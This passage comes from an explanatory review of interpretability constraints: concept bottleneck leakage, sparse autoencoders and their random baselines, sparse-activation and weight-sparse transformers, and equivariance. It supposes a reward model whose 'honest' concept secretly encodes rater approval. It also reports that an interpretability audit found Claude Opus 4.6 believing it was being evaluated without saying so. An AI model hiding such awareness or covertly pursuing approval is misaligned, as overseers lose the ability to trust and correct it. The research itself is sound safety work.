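Here c is the true concept, ĉ the model's score for it and y the correct answer. I is mutual information, and H(y) is the entropy of the answer. With two equally likely species, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept is the same for every bird, so I(c; y) = 0. The score determines the species, so I(ĉ; y) = 1. The leakage is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the highest possible value.

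Leakage can make a correct intervention produce a wrong answer. In the bird experiments, Koh and colleagues marked an attribute as present by setting its score to the 95th percentile of its usual range. In this example that is 0.9, so a person who confirms that a raven has black wings would change the model's answer from "raven" to "crow".

Joint training encourages this kind of code. With the usual logarithmic loss, a score of 0.9 for a concept that is present gives a loss of −ln 0.9 = 0.11, and a score of 0.7 gives 0.36, for an average concept loss of 0.23. A model that can't tell the species apart has to give each a probability of one half, for an answer loss of ln 2 = 0.69, while the leaking model can bring its answer loss close to zero. Leaking therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 3, and Koh and colleagues used 0.01 for the birds. Raising λ doesn't solve the problem,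 because scores of 0.99 and 0.97 also separate the species perfectly and lower the total loss for any λ up to about 34.

An encoder that never sees the answers has no incentive to encode extra information about them. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) trained models with a single concept at a time. Independent and sequential models predicted the answer about as well as a predictor given the true concept. Joint models learned more about the answer than the concept contained, so they had in effect "no concept bottleneck".

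If the concept were "honest" and the answer were a human rater's approval, the same code could assign 0.9 to honest answers the rater likes and 0.7 to honest answers the rater dislikes. Anyone who checked the honesty unit would find it perfectly accurate, even though the model would be rewarding approval.

### Sufficient but not minimal

*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega, 2025) traces leakage to the concept loss. This loss makes each variable sufficient for its concept, meaning that the concept can be read from the variable, but nothing makes the variable minimal, meaning that it contains only the concept. In the worst case, one variable could encode the whole input and still satisfy the loss.

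Their minimal concept bottleneck model adds a third term. Written as a loss, with zⱼ for the variable that belongs to concept cⱼ, the objective is:

loss = answer loss + β × concept loss + γ × Σⱼ KL(p(zⱼ|x) ‖ q(zⱼ|cⱼ))

The added term is an information bottleneck, which penalizes any information a variable retains about the input beyond its concept. The encoder outputs a mean for each variable and adds noise with a variance of 1, which gives the distribution p(zⱼ|x). The distribution q(zⱼ|cⱼ) also has a variance of 1, but its mean is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The KL divergence between the two distributions is then half the squared distance between their means.

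Crows and ravens both have black wings, so the encoder now has the same target, 3, for both, and encoding them differently adds to the penalty. Without the noise, a predictor could still tell 2.99 from 3.01, but with a variance of 1 it has almost no chance. The target also gives a person a definite value to set when correcting a concept, so the percentile trick is no longer needed.

To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues chose properties of the images that were not on the concept list. They trained one classifier to predict each property from the true concepts, and another to predict it from both the concepts and the model's representation. The leakage figures below are the average reduction in uncertainty from adding the representation, as a share of each property's total uncertainty. The minimal models are those with the largest γ.

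| Data set | Leakage, ordinary bottleneck | Leakage, minimal bottleneck | Accuracy, ordinary bottleneck | Accuracy, minimal bottleneck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects in varying positions) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| 3DShapes | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Bird species | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animal classes | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

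The 3DShapes task was to name an object's shape, and the listed concepts contained little information about shape. Models whose predictors received only yes-or-no concept values also got about 30% right, so the ordinary bottleneck model's perfect score must have come mostly from information that was not in its concepts.

On CIFAR-10 the penalty hardly reduced leakage. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is difficult on highly varied images. This is probably because the encoder often can't reliably detect whether a concept is present. Its predictions were correct about 85% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 100% on the two synthetic data sets. When its prediction is uncertain, the encoder minimizes the penalty by outputting a value between −3 and 3 that reflects how likely the concept looks in that image. That value carries information about the image beyond whether the concept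 is present.

Results also differ on how much the penalty lowers concept accuracy. In experiments by Almudévar and colleagues, even the largest γ lowered it by no more than about half a percentage point. When Alshami and colleagues trained minimal models, concept accuracy was 72% on the birds and 77% on a data set of labelled object parts, where the other models reached at least 95%. The method may be sensitive to its settings.

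### Yes-or-no concepts

A simpler way to reduce leakage is to round the scores. In a hard bottleneck, the predictor receives only whether each concept is present, so crows and ravens are both recorded as having black wings. A soft bottleneck passes on graded scores or longer lists of numbers. Alshami and colleagues compared three hard and three soft models on three data sets, and found almost no leakage in the hard models and consistently more in the soft ones. Their leakage measure covers one concept at a time, so it would miss information that the predictor can recover only by combining several scores.

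How much accuracy a hard bottleneck loses depends on the list of concepts. PartImageNet has only 40 labelled parts, such as heads and wheels, for 158 classes of object. A predictor given the true parts chose the right class about 12% of the time. The hard models reached 9–10% and the soft models 71–75%, close to the 77% of an unconstrained network. Both the hard and soft models predicted the parts with at least 98% accuracy. On the birds, where the concepts describe the classes much better, hard and soft models were about equally accurate.

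Accurate concept scores may also come from the wrong evidence. Koh and colleagues set the bird labels by majority vote, so every bird of a species had the same attributes. A network trained on these labels could recognize the species first and then output its attributes, instead of inferring the species from the attributes as intended. Alshami and colleagues tested models on synthetic images in which one attribute had been swapped for another. The models detected the new attribute in only 28–34% of cases, worse than chance, which suggests that they had memorized a set of attributes for each species. Skirzyński and colleagues found that 72 of 123 papers on concept bottlenecks since 2020 used this bird data set, so the problem may affect much of the field's evidence.

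*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) uses correlations between concepts to recover some of the accuracy that hard models lose. Suppose half the people in a set of photographs are dressed up. Dressed-up people wear earrings with probability 0.9 and, independently, a necklace with probability 0.9, while for everyone else both probabilities are 0.1. If a user confirms that someone is wearing earrings, the probability that the person is dressed up rises from 0.5 to 0.9, and the probability of a necklace rises from 0.5 to 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Park's model learns such hidden groups without labels for them and updates every other concept in this way after each correction.

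On the bird dataset, five corrections raised its accuracy to 96.9%, compared with 76.8% for a standard hard model. Real users would probably gain less, because the dataset gives every bird of a species the same labels. Each correction therefore helps identify the species, even when the individual bird has an unusual attribute.

### Accuracy with random concepts

Some newer bottleneck models need no concept labels. They use a vision-language model, which turns images and phrases into lists of numbers called embeddings, and is trained so that an image and a phrase describing it have similar embeddings. Each concept is a phrase, and its score is the dot product of its embedding and the image's, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. A linear layer then predicts the class from the scores.

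*Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) describes a serious problem with this design, crediting the finding to earlier studies by Yan, Shang and their colleagues. As the number of concepts approaches d, the model stays accurate even if the concepts are random and unrelated to the task. For example, it might classify cats using "doors" and "body paint".

This is because the linear layer can recover the whole embedding from the concept scores. Suppose an image's embedding has two numbers, a and b, and the embeddings of "doors" and "body paint" are (1, 1) and (1, −1). The scores are then a + b and a − b. Half their sum is a, and half their difference is b, so the linear layer can compute anything from the scores that it could have computed from the embedding. The same holds for almost any d random concepts, because d different weighted sums of d numbers nearly always determine those numbers.

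High accuracy is therefore no evidence that the named concepts matter. A fairer test is to compare the model's accuracy using sensible concepts with its accuracy using the same number of random ones. A reward model that scored answers on hundreds of virtues could fail this test too, even if the list looked good.

One remedy is to use fewer concepts for each prediction. Wang and Paschke arrange the classes in a tree and give each branching point its own small set of concepts, so a prediction mainly uses the concepts along its path. They report that this matched the accuracy of a flat bottleneck with the same total number of concepts, and that random concepts became less useful.

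### When the list of concepts is incomplete

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that some leakage is necessary. A list of concepts is complete only if the input gives no further information about the answer once the concepts are known, or I(Y; X | C) = 0. Real lists are rarely close to complete. If scales aren't on the list, a model that can use only the listed concepts will struggle to recognize reptiles. Lists written by language models don't solve this, since concept-based models that use them still tend to be less accurate than unconstrained networks.

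Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it supplies the missing information and the model still responds properly to corrections. To encourage this, the training objective includes the answer loss measured after all the concepts are set to their true values. In the crow and raven example, a model trained with this objective would have to store the difference between the species somewhere other than the value a user overwrites.

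Critics object that users can't reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning from its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no concept-based model can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list of concepts. This reply is weaker when leaky models are compared with hard bottlenecks, because a hard bottleneck's predictions depend only on yes-or-no concept values, and a user can reconstruct even a poor prediction from those. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that the worry about leakage helping models learn spurious shortcuts is legitimate, but regards it as a problem of neural networks in general and doesn't try to answer it.

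Any list of human values would almost certainly be incomplete, and a strict bottleneck would ignore whatever the list left out. A leaky bottleneck could take account of the missing values through an unnamed channel, but that channel could also carry information about the rater's approval.

Leakage that looks benign can still do harm when people correct only some of the concepts. That is the normal case, since a model may have hundreds of concepts and a person will check a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), who include Espinosa Zarlenga, study this in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as:

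η(S) = average loss after correcting S − average loss before

Suppose an x-ray model misses a bone spur, but its side channel indicates that the knee is one grade worse than the listed concepts suggest, so the model's grade is right. A radiologist then marks the bone spur as present, and the predictor adds a grade for it. The side channel hasn't changed, so the final grade is one too high.

Espinosa Zarlenga proposed two conditions for benign leakage. The representation should hold all the missing information about the answer, and information about each listed concept should be in that concept's own variable. Verghese and colleagues prove that these conditions do not rule out harm. They construct cases in which the second condition holds exactly and the first holds as closely as one likes, yet correcting the concept raises the expected squared error by more than any chosen amount. Increases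 this large come from very large errors on a few inputs. A correction affects only the inputs on which the model had the concept wrong, so it can't spoil more answers than there are such inputs.

In experiments by Verghese and colleagues, less complete concept lists were associated with more harm from corrections. Training on the loss after all corrections reduced the harm when people corrected everything, but did not reliably prevent harm from partial corrections. They added a penalty for any rise in the loss as corrections are made one by one. With both objectives, partial corrections did harm less often and less severely, and the concepts and answers remained as accurate.

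Another response is to find the concepts missing from the list. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, look for relations between known concepts that make sense only if there is a further concept. Their example is a traveller who knows only the distances to the North and South Poles. On the Earth's surface, one distance grows as the other shrinks. But a traveller who goes underground gets closer to both poles at once, which is puzzling without the concept of depth.

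To detect such cases, Parisini and colleagues compare the concepts of a bottleneck model with features that another model has learned without labels. They look for a feature whose relations to two known concepts imply that those concepts should rise and fall together, but that move in opposite directions in the bottleneck model, or the reverse. In 50 simulations each of a round and a flat Earth, their measure of such mismatches was higher for the round one, where depth matters. It distinguished the two worlds only when they weighted similarities by their effect on the answer, not when they used ordinary geometric similarity. The method can show that a concept is missing from the list, but someone still has to identify and name it.

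## Sparsity in activations and in weights

A developer who cannot list every relevant concept can impose sparsity instead. Sparse activations mean that only a few units respond to any one input, and sparse weights mean that each unit connects to only a few others. Researchers hope that a unit constrained in either way will have a single meaning.

### Superposition

Neurons in ordinary networks often seem to have several meanings. The most famous example, as Cammarata recounts in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and their usual explanation is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in its activation space instead of a neuron of its own. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues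 (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, write the idea as an equation:

x = a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₘfₘ

Here x is a list of n activations, each f is the direction of one feature, and each a is the strength of that feature in the current input. The number of features, m, is much larger than n, but nearly all the a's are zero for any one input.

That last condition makes superposition workable. Suppose two neurons represent three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, with strength 1, measuring along its direction gives 1 and measuring along the other two gives −0.5, so a unit that ignores negative values identifies it correctly. If all three are present with equal strength, they cancel out, and both neurons' activations are zero, just as they would be with no features present. Single neurons would also look confusing, because even if one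 feature points along the first neuron's axis, that neuron's activation changes with all three features.

A sparsity penalty can also exclude the 45-degree rotation that an independence penalty fails to exclude. For example, two independent features might each be absent (0) or present (1), with a penalty equal to the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. When only one feature is present, the penalty is 1 in the original coordinates and about 1.41 in the rotated ones (0.71 for each coordinate). When both are present, it is 2 in the original coordinates and 1.41 in the rotated ones. The average penalty is lower in the original coordinates as long as each feature is present less than about 59% of the time.

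Features that nearly always occur together are harder to separate, because the sparsity penalty is 1.41 when one unit represents both and 2 when each has its own unit. If most answers that please a rater also benefit the user, the penalty somewhat favors merging the features for pleasing the rater and benefiting the user.

### Describing a finished model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to undo superposition. Researchers run text through a finished language model, record the activations at one layer, and train a second, much wider network to rebuild them from a few active units:

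z = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

x̂ = W₂z + b₂

loss = average of ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × Σⱼ |zⱼ|

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The loss is the squared error of the reconstruction x̂ plus a sparsity penalty. Each column of W₂ is the autoencoder's estimate of one feature's direction. The autoencoder typically has 16 to 64 times as many units as there are activations. Some designs impose sparsity directly. TopK, for example, has no penalty and keeps only the k units with the largest values for each input.

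Training the autoencoder does not change the language model, so the loss constrains only a description of the model. A language model that had learned to please its raters would keep doing so however sparse the description became. The description affects the model only if developers use it, for example to block certain features during fine-tuning.

A sparse autoencoder's reconstruction of a model's activations leaves out some of the information the model uses. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing the activations at one layer with this reconstruction usually makes the model only as good at predicting text as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The estimate is extrapolated from scaling trends and concerns the autoencoders of 2024.

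### Random baselines

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so Korznikov and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial activations whose features they had chosen. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and built each data point from about 20 of them. They trained four leading SAE designs, giving each the correct number of units and the correct sparsity.

In the more realistic version of the test, some features were far more common than others. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance in the data, but TopK recovered 43% of the true features, while the other three recovered only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most common. The reconstruction loss favors common features because missing a rare one adds very little to the average error.

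When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other three still recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues attribute the difference to TopK's strict limit on active units, which leaves fewer alternative ways to reconstruct the data. So sparsity can identify the true features when the data fit its assumptions and the limit is strict, but good reconstruction is not evidence that it has.

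The researchers trained three kinds of deliberately restricted autoencoder on real language models. The first had random feature directions that training could not change. The second had a random encoder, so chance determined which inputs each unit responded to. In the third, called "soft-frozen", training could change the feature directions but had to keep their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.) If the standard tests detect meaningful features, fully trained autoencoders should easily beat all three.

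Korznikov and colleagues found that fully trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) scored about the same as the baselines on three tests. In the interpretability test, a language model describes a unit from the text that activates it, and the score measures how well that description predicts the unit's response to other text. The baselines scored 0.87 and the trained SAEs 0.90. On probing, which tests whether a single unit can identify a concept such as sentiment, the scores were 0.69 and 0.72. The editing test copies values from "Tokyo" into "Paris" and checks whether the model then places Paris in Japan but still gives French as its language. The baselines scored 0.73 and the trained SAEs 0.72.

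The soft-frozen version accounts for much of this, and it still left plenty of room to learn. The activations in the main experiments had 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. A direction that keeps a similarity of 0.8 to its random starting point can still reach 0.6 with a true feature. The gaps were wider with fully frozen parts. Explained variance fell from 0.85 to about 0.6 in one design, and editing scores fell from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another.

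Probing scores, however, stayed high even when the feature directions were completely random. With tens of thousands of units to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. A bottleneck model that classifies cats accurately using "doors" and "body paint" has much the same problem. Anyone who searches an SAE for an "honesty" unit should therefore run the same search on a random baseline.

### Whether the same features come back

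If a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found a model's real features, another training run should find them again. Paulo and Belrose reported that SAEs trained on the same data with different random seeds learned substantially different features. To test whether the amount of data matters, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, matched the features of SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens (words or pieces of words) with those of a reference SAE trained on 500 million. For one design on Google's Gemma 2 2B model, the share of close matches rose from 2% at 5 million tokens to 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with the smaller amounts of data, so an SAE can reconstruct well while its features would still change substantially with more data.

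Ghosh and colleagues also prove that the features from a smaller sample will eventually match those from the full data. The proof assumes that both runs have the same objective, that there is enough data to estimate it, and that training finds the best solution. It also assumes identifiability, which is in doubt for real language models.

A reasonable defense of SAEs, which Ghosh and colleagues credit to Gerasimov and colleagues, is that the unstable features contribute little to reconstruction or prediction and lie in small subspaces that do recur from run to run. In the case of the rotated pair, one run might learn size and brightness, and another the two mixtures of them. No feature in the first run matches one in the second, yet the two pairs span the same plane. The mismatch hardly matters to someone who only wants to know what information is present, but it matters a great deal to someone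 who wants to turn down a model's wish to please without changing its concern for the user, if those two happen to share a plane.

### Supervised features

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE units line up with concepts chosen in advance. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, on questions about 1,000 invented people. Each question concerned one of six relations, such as birth date, employer or university. An ordinary SAE scored 0.000 for all six relations on the Mutual Information Gap, which compares the best unit for a concept with the second-best.

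They then continued training with one unit reserved for each relation and added three terms to the loss:

- one trains the right unit to respond to each relation;
- one penalizes correlations between the reserved units and the thousands of others;
- one trains the reserved units to predict the answer to the question.

After this, the reserved units identified the relation in 91% of questions with new wording. They also gave some control over the model. When the researchers added the direction of the "university" unit to the activations for a question about a birth date, GPT-2 answered "Wesleyan University". At the best strength, such swaps produced exactly the right answer for the new relation about 85% of the time, but at five times that strength the rate fell to 23%.

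Yang and colleagues also tested the method with one term removed at a time. Without the correlation penalty, the units still identified the relation 69% of the time, but swaps almost never worked (under 5%). They take this as a sign of leakage, meaning that other units still carried information about the relation, so changing the reserved unit was not enough. In a harder task with two linked relations, a linear probe recognized the relations almost perfectly, but steering with the probe's directions worked less well than steering with the reserved units.

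AlignSAE is in effect a concept bottleneck with an enormous side channel, fitted to a model after training. It therefore needs people to list and label the concepts, a step that sparsity was supposed to make unnecessary. The main experiments used synthetic questions about clear-cut relations. Yang and colleagues leave fuzzier concepts to future work, and these would presumably include most human values.

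### The case for sparse autoencoders

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests rather than of SAEs themselves. The interpretability researcher Neel Nanda defended SAEs on more practical grounds in a reply to Bushnaq, guessing that they could be useful tools despite their flaws. A researcher exploring an unfamiliar model needs only some good leads to test by other means, not a complete or unique list of features.

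A concept may also need more than one unit. In *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) treat a concept as a set of inputs and work out when a group of units can pick out exactly that set by all being active together. Each ReLU unit is active on one side of a flat boundary. On a scale from hostile to fawning, a single unit can pick out everything above some point, but picking out the middle takes two units, one active above a lower limit and the other active below an upper limit.

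No number of units can pick out both extremes while excluding the middle, since any unit active at both ends is active everywhere between them. More generally, a group of units can separate a concept only if nothing else lies in the concept's convex hull, the region formed by filling in the space between its members. These results concern what units can represent, and training may not find the right units. They still suggest that a poor score for the best single unit is weaker evidence against an SAE than it looks.

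Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the polysemantic neurons of InceptionV1, an early image model, came mostly from fixable problems with its architecture and from weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had seemed interpretable, but 99–100% of them were after ordinary architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data.

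A companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), presents the neurons of language models as sparse, predictable and easy to describe briefly. Part of the evidence, as summarized in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), is that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one kind of model raised its loss by only 2.9%. If Goodfire's researchers are right, ordinary training already produces much of the structure that an SAE is meant to recover. Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the work is only weeks old.

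Two of the main laboratories in the field have changed their priorities. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to more immediate problems. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a similar shift at Anthropic. The team's long-term aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable parts. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

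One of Lindsey's reasons is urgency. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their reasoning, and Anthropic increasingly has to investigate why a model misbehaved. Lindsey also reports that a complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while translating activations into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already bases production monitors on such tools, though the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

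One of these tools replaces the sparse code with language. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) trains one model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which Claude believed it was being evaluated but did not say so. The training does not explicitly reward faithful explanations, so the researchers checked their findings by other methods. Like an SAE, the method constrains a description of an already trained model.

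### Sparse activations in the model itself

Developers can impose the same kind of limit on the language model. A transformer, the standard design for language models, alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in a text, and MLP layers, whose neurons process the information at each position. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small transformers on children's stories. In their main model, at most 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer could be active at any position.

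On an interpretability test like the one for SAEs, this model's neurons scored 0.866, where guessing gives 0.5. Neurons scored 0.605 in an ordinary model with the same loss and 0.667 in an ordinary model with the same number of neurons. The neurons in these ordinary models do not look easy to interpret, although the models were tiny and the test allowed only one short description for each neuron.

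Individual predictions were also easy to trace. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the model predicted "eat" with a probability of 0.98, and 11 neurons were enough to reproduce 95% of that. Setting the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value made "eat" much less likely and verbs such as "spin" more likely.

Because the model adds up the contributions of a small, known set of neurons, it also provides a test of SAEs on real language. An SAE trained on one layer's output found directions with an average cosine similarity of only 0.465 to those of the true neurons. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's output from its input, reached 0.709, so a layer's input and output together apparently reveal more about its neurons than its output alone.

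The cost of this kind of sparsity seems modest. Across 35 models, with M for the relative width of the MLP layers and K for the number of neurons allowed to be active, the loss roughly followed this formula:

loss = 1.696 × M^(−0.038) × K^(−0.015)

By this formula, cutting K from 64 to 8 requires layers about 2.3 times as wide to keep the loss the same. All 35 models had five layers, so nobody knows whether the formula holds for large models.

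### Weight-sparse transformers

Even if every neuron has a clear meaning, thousands of connections between them can make the computation impossible to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) limited the connections directly by training transformers on Python code with almost all of the weights set to zero.

At each training step, a standard optimizer updates the weights to reduce the prediction error, and then the procedure keeps only a limited number of weights in each matrix, those largest in absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. For example, if a matrix held only the four weights (0.9, −0.4, 0.1, 0.05) and the limit were two, it would become (0.9, −0.4, 0, 0). A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. The limit starts loose and tightens during training. In the sparsest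 models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero by the end. Gao and colleagues also limited the activations, but much less strictly, keeping about a quarter of them nonzero.

With so few connections, a network can't easily spread one concept across many neurons. To test whether this made the models easier to understand, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of code. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to track whether a variable holds a set or a string.

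For each task, they looked for the smallest part of the network, called a circuit, that could perform it. They gave every node (such as a neuron or an attention channel) a switch. Switching a node off fixes its activation at its average over the training data, so it no longer responds to the input. An optimizer then adjusted the switches to keep both the task error and the number of active nodes low. An on-off switch has no useful slope, so the optimizer used the slope of a smooth curve instead. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a probability of about 86%.

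Gao and colleagues measured a circuit's size by counting its edges, the nonzero weights that connect its nodes. On average, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with a similar loss on the training data. The circuits were also necessary, because switching off only the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on that circuit's task.

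### Two circuits

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. In the first MLP layer, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The model then writes a double mark if that value is positive and a single mark if it is negative. The parts involved have 41 connections to the whole network, and this circuit uses 9 of them, so they do little outside this task.

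A second circuit determines whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over all the preceding text, and outputs two closing brackets if the average is high enough. This suggests that the circuit could fail on long lists, because the same number of opening brackets produces a lower average in longer text. Two opening brackets average 0.1 over 20 tokens but 0.01 over 200.

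Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would fail on long nested lists, and it did, closing them with one bracket instead of two. They also made it close a flat list with two brackets by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before the list. The failure on long lists occurred not only in the extracted circuit but also in the complete model and in ordinary models of similar ability. The successful prediction is better evidence that they understood the model than an interpretability score, because nobody had yet observed the behaviour and the prediction could easily have been wrong.

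The researchers hand-picked circuits that looked simple, and each took about a day's work. Other circuits were messier. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the network, and the researchers left out further components with another 1,217. In the more complex tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

### Individual weights

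A circuit explains what a weight does in one task, but it may do something different in other tasks. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, asked whether a short rule could describe when a weight matters across all the text a model handles. They set each sampled weight to zero in turn and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then proposed rules, such as "the word follows an opening quotation mark".

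To score a rule, they measured the loss while keeping the weight only where the rule applies, and again while keeping it only where the rule does not apply. Suppose removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.010. If keeping it only where the rule applies reduces that rise to 0.002, this recovers 80% of the effect. If keeping it only where the rule does not apply reduces the rise to 0.009, this recovers 10%. The score is the lower of 0.80 and 1 − 0.10, which is 0.80. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to no more than half of the text. The second condition excludes rules so broad that they are uninformative.

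| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on code (from Gao and colleagues) | 15.0% |
| Sparse, trained on stories | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, trained on stories | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, trained on general text (Pythia-70m) | 0.4% |

These figures count only rules that also held on ten further samples of text. The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, because they have the same architecture, and there sparsity raised the rate about sixfold. In the sparse models, roughly a quarter of the weights with the largest effects had a reliable rule, but most nonzero weights did not. These rules also describe when a weight matters without explaining what it computes.

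### Cost and scale

Gao and colleagues estimate that their sparse-weight models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power, for both training and use, as ordinary models of similar ability. At a fixed total size, having fewer nonzero weights made circuits simpler but predictions worse. Making the whole model larger while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same improved both. But Gao and colleagues could not go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights without losing interpretability, and they consider sparse-weight models unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still lists this limit as a challenge.

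One way round the expense of training sparse models is to connect a sparse model to an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained sparse models together with "bridges", small networks that convert between the two models' activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to transfer the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark. A similar edit for a different task had a weaker effect. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow area such as deception, refusal or goal-seeking. That would bring the method closer to learned values than tasks involving quotation marks and brackets do.

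*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang et al., 2026) extracts circuits without training a sparse model. It approximates a weight matrix W from an already trained model as the product of two sparse matrices, A × B. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit with only a few incoming and outgoing connections, and researchers can switch these units off one at a time. The method needed less than 1% as much data as methods such as transcoders to reach the same approximation quality, and its circuits usually had fewer connections.

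Yan and colleagues applied this factorization to a single matrix in Qwen3.5-27B, which is far larger than any weight-sparse transformer. They replaced all the attention and MLP matrices at once only in the smallest version of GPT-2, where they had to retrain the remaining weights to correct the accumulated errors. The factorization makes sparse circuits practical in larger models by giving up the constraint on learning. Like an SAE, it describes a network after training has set whatever values the network has.

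## Symmetry, distribution and position in the latent space

Sparsity limits how many units respond to an input, but not how the representations of different inputs relate to each other. A developer can constrain these relationships by building a symmetry into the layers, requiring the representations to follow a certain distribution, or reserving a position in the latent space for a chosen concept.

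### Equivariance

A layer is equivariant to a change in its input if its output changes in a known, corresponding way. For shifts of an image x, this means:

f(shift(x)) = shift(f(x))

Suppose an image is a row of six pixels, (0, 0, 5, 5, 0, 0), and a layer subtracts from each pixel the one to its left, treating the last pixel as the left neighbour of the first. The output is (0, 0, 5, 0, −5, 0), which marks the edges of the bright patch. Shifting the image one place to the right gives (0, 0, 0, 5, 5, 0), and the output also shifts one place to the right, to (0, 0, 0, 5, 0, −5). A linear layer behaves this way for every image if and only if it uses the same weights at every position, as convolutional networks do. Invariance is the special case in which the output does not change, as with the sum of the squared outputs in this example, which is 50 before and after the shift.

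A network that learns to detect an edge in one place can therefore detect it everywhere. The title of *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) refers to this benefit, which is generalisation to transformed inputs that never appeared in training.

The developer has to know which symmetry the task has but doesn't have to label any concepts. But the symmetry does not determine what the layer detects, since adding neighbouring pixels is just as equivariant as subtracting them. Similarly, a reward model that compares two answers should reverse its output when they swap places. A model that always prefers the more pleasing answer meets this requirement, and so does one that always prefers the more useful answer. Equivariance alone therefore doesn't identify a concept that the developer could remove or steer.

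### A Gaussian latent space

A joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA) turns several views of the same thing, such as different crops of a photograph, into embeddings and learns to predict one view's embedding from another's. Because it never reconstructs the image, the prediction task alone does not prevent collapse, in which every image gets the same embedding.

Earlier methods used a collection of training tricks to avoid collapse. Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, replaced them with a single constraint. The embeddings must follow an isotropic Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution with the same spread in every direction:

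loss = (1 − λ) × prediction loss + λ × SIGReg

To compute SIGReg, the training procedure picks random directions, measures how far each embedding in a batch extends along each one, and compares these numbers with a standard normal distribution. If x is the number for one embedding and N is the batch size, the penalty for one direction is:

N × ∫ |average of e^(itx) − e^(−t²/2)|² × e^(−t²/2) dt

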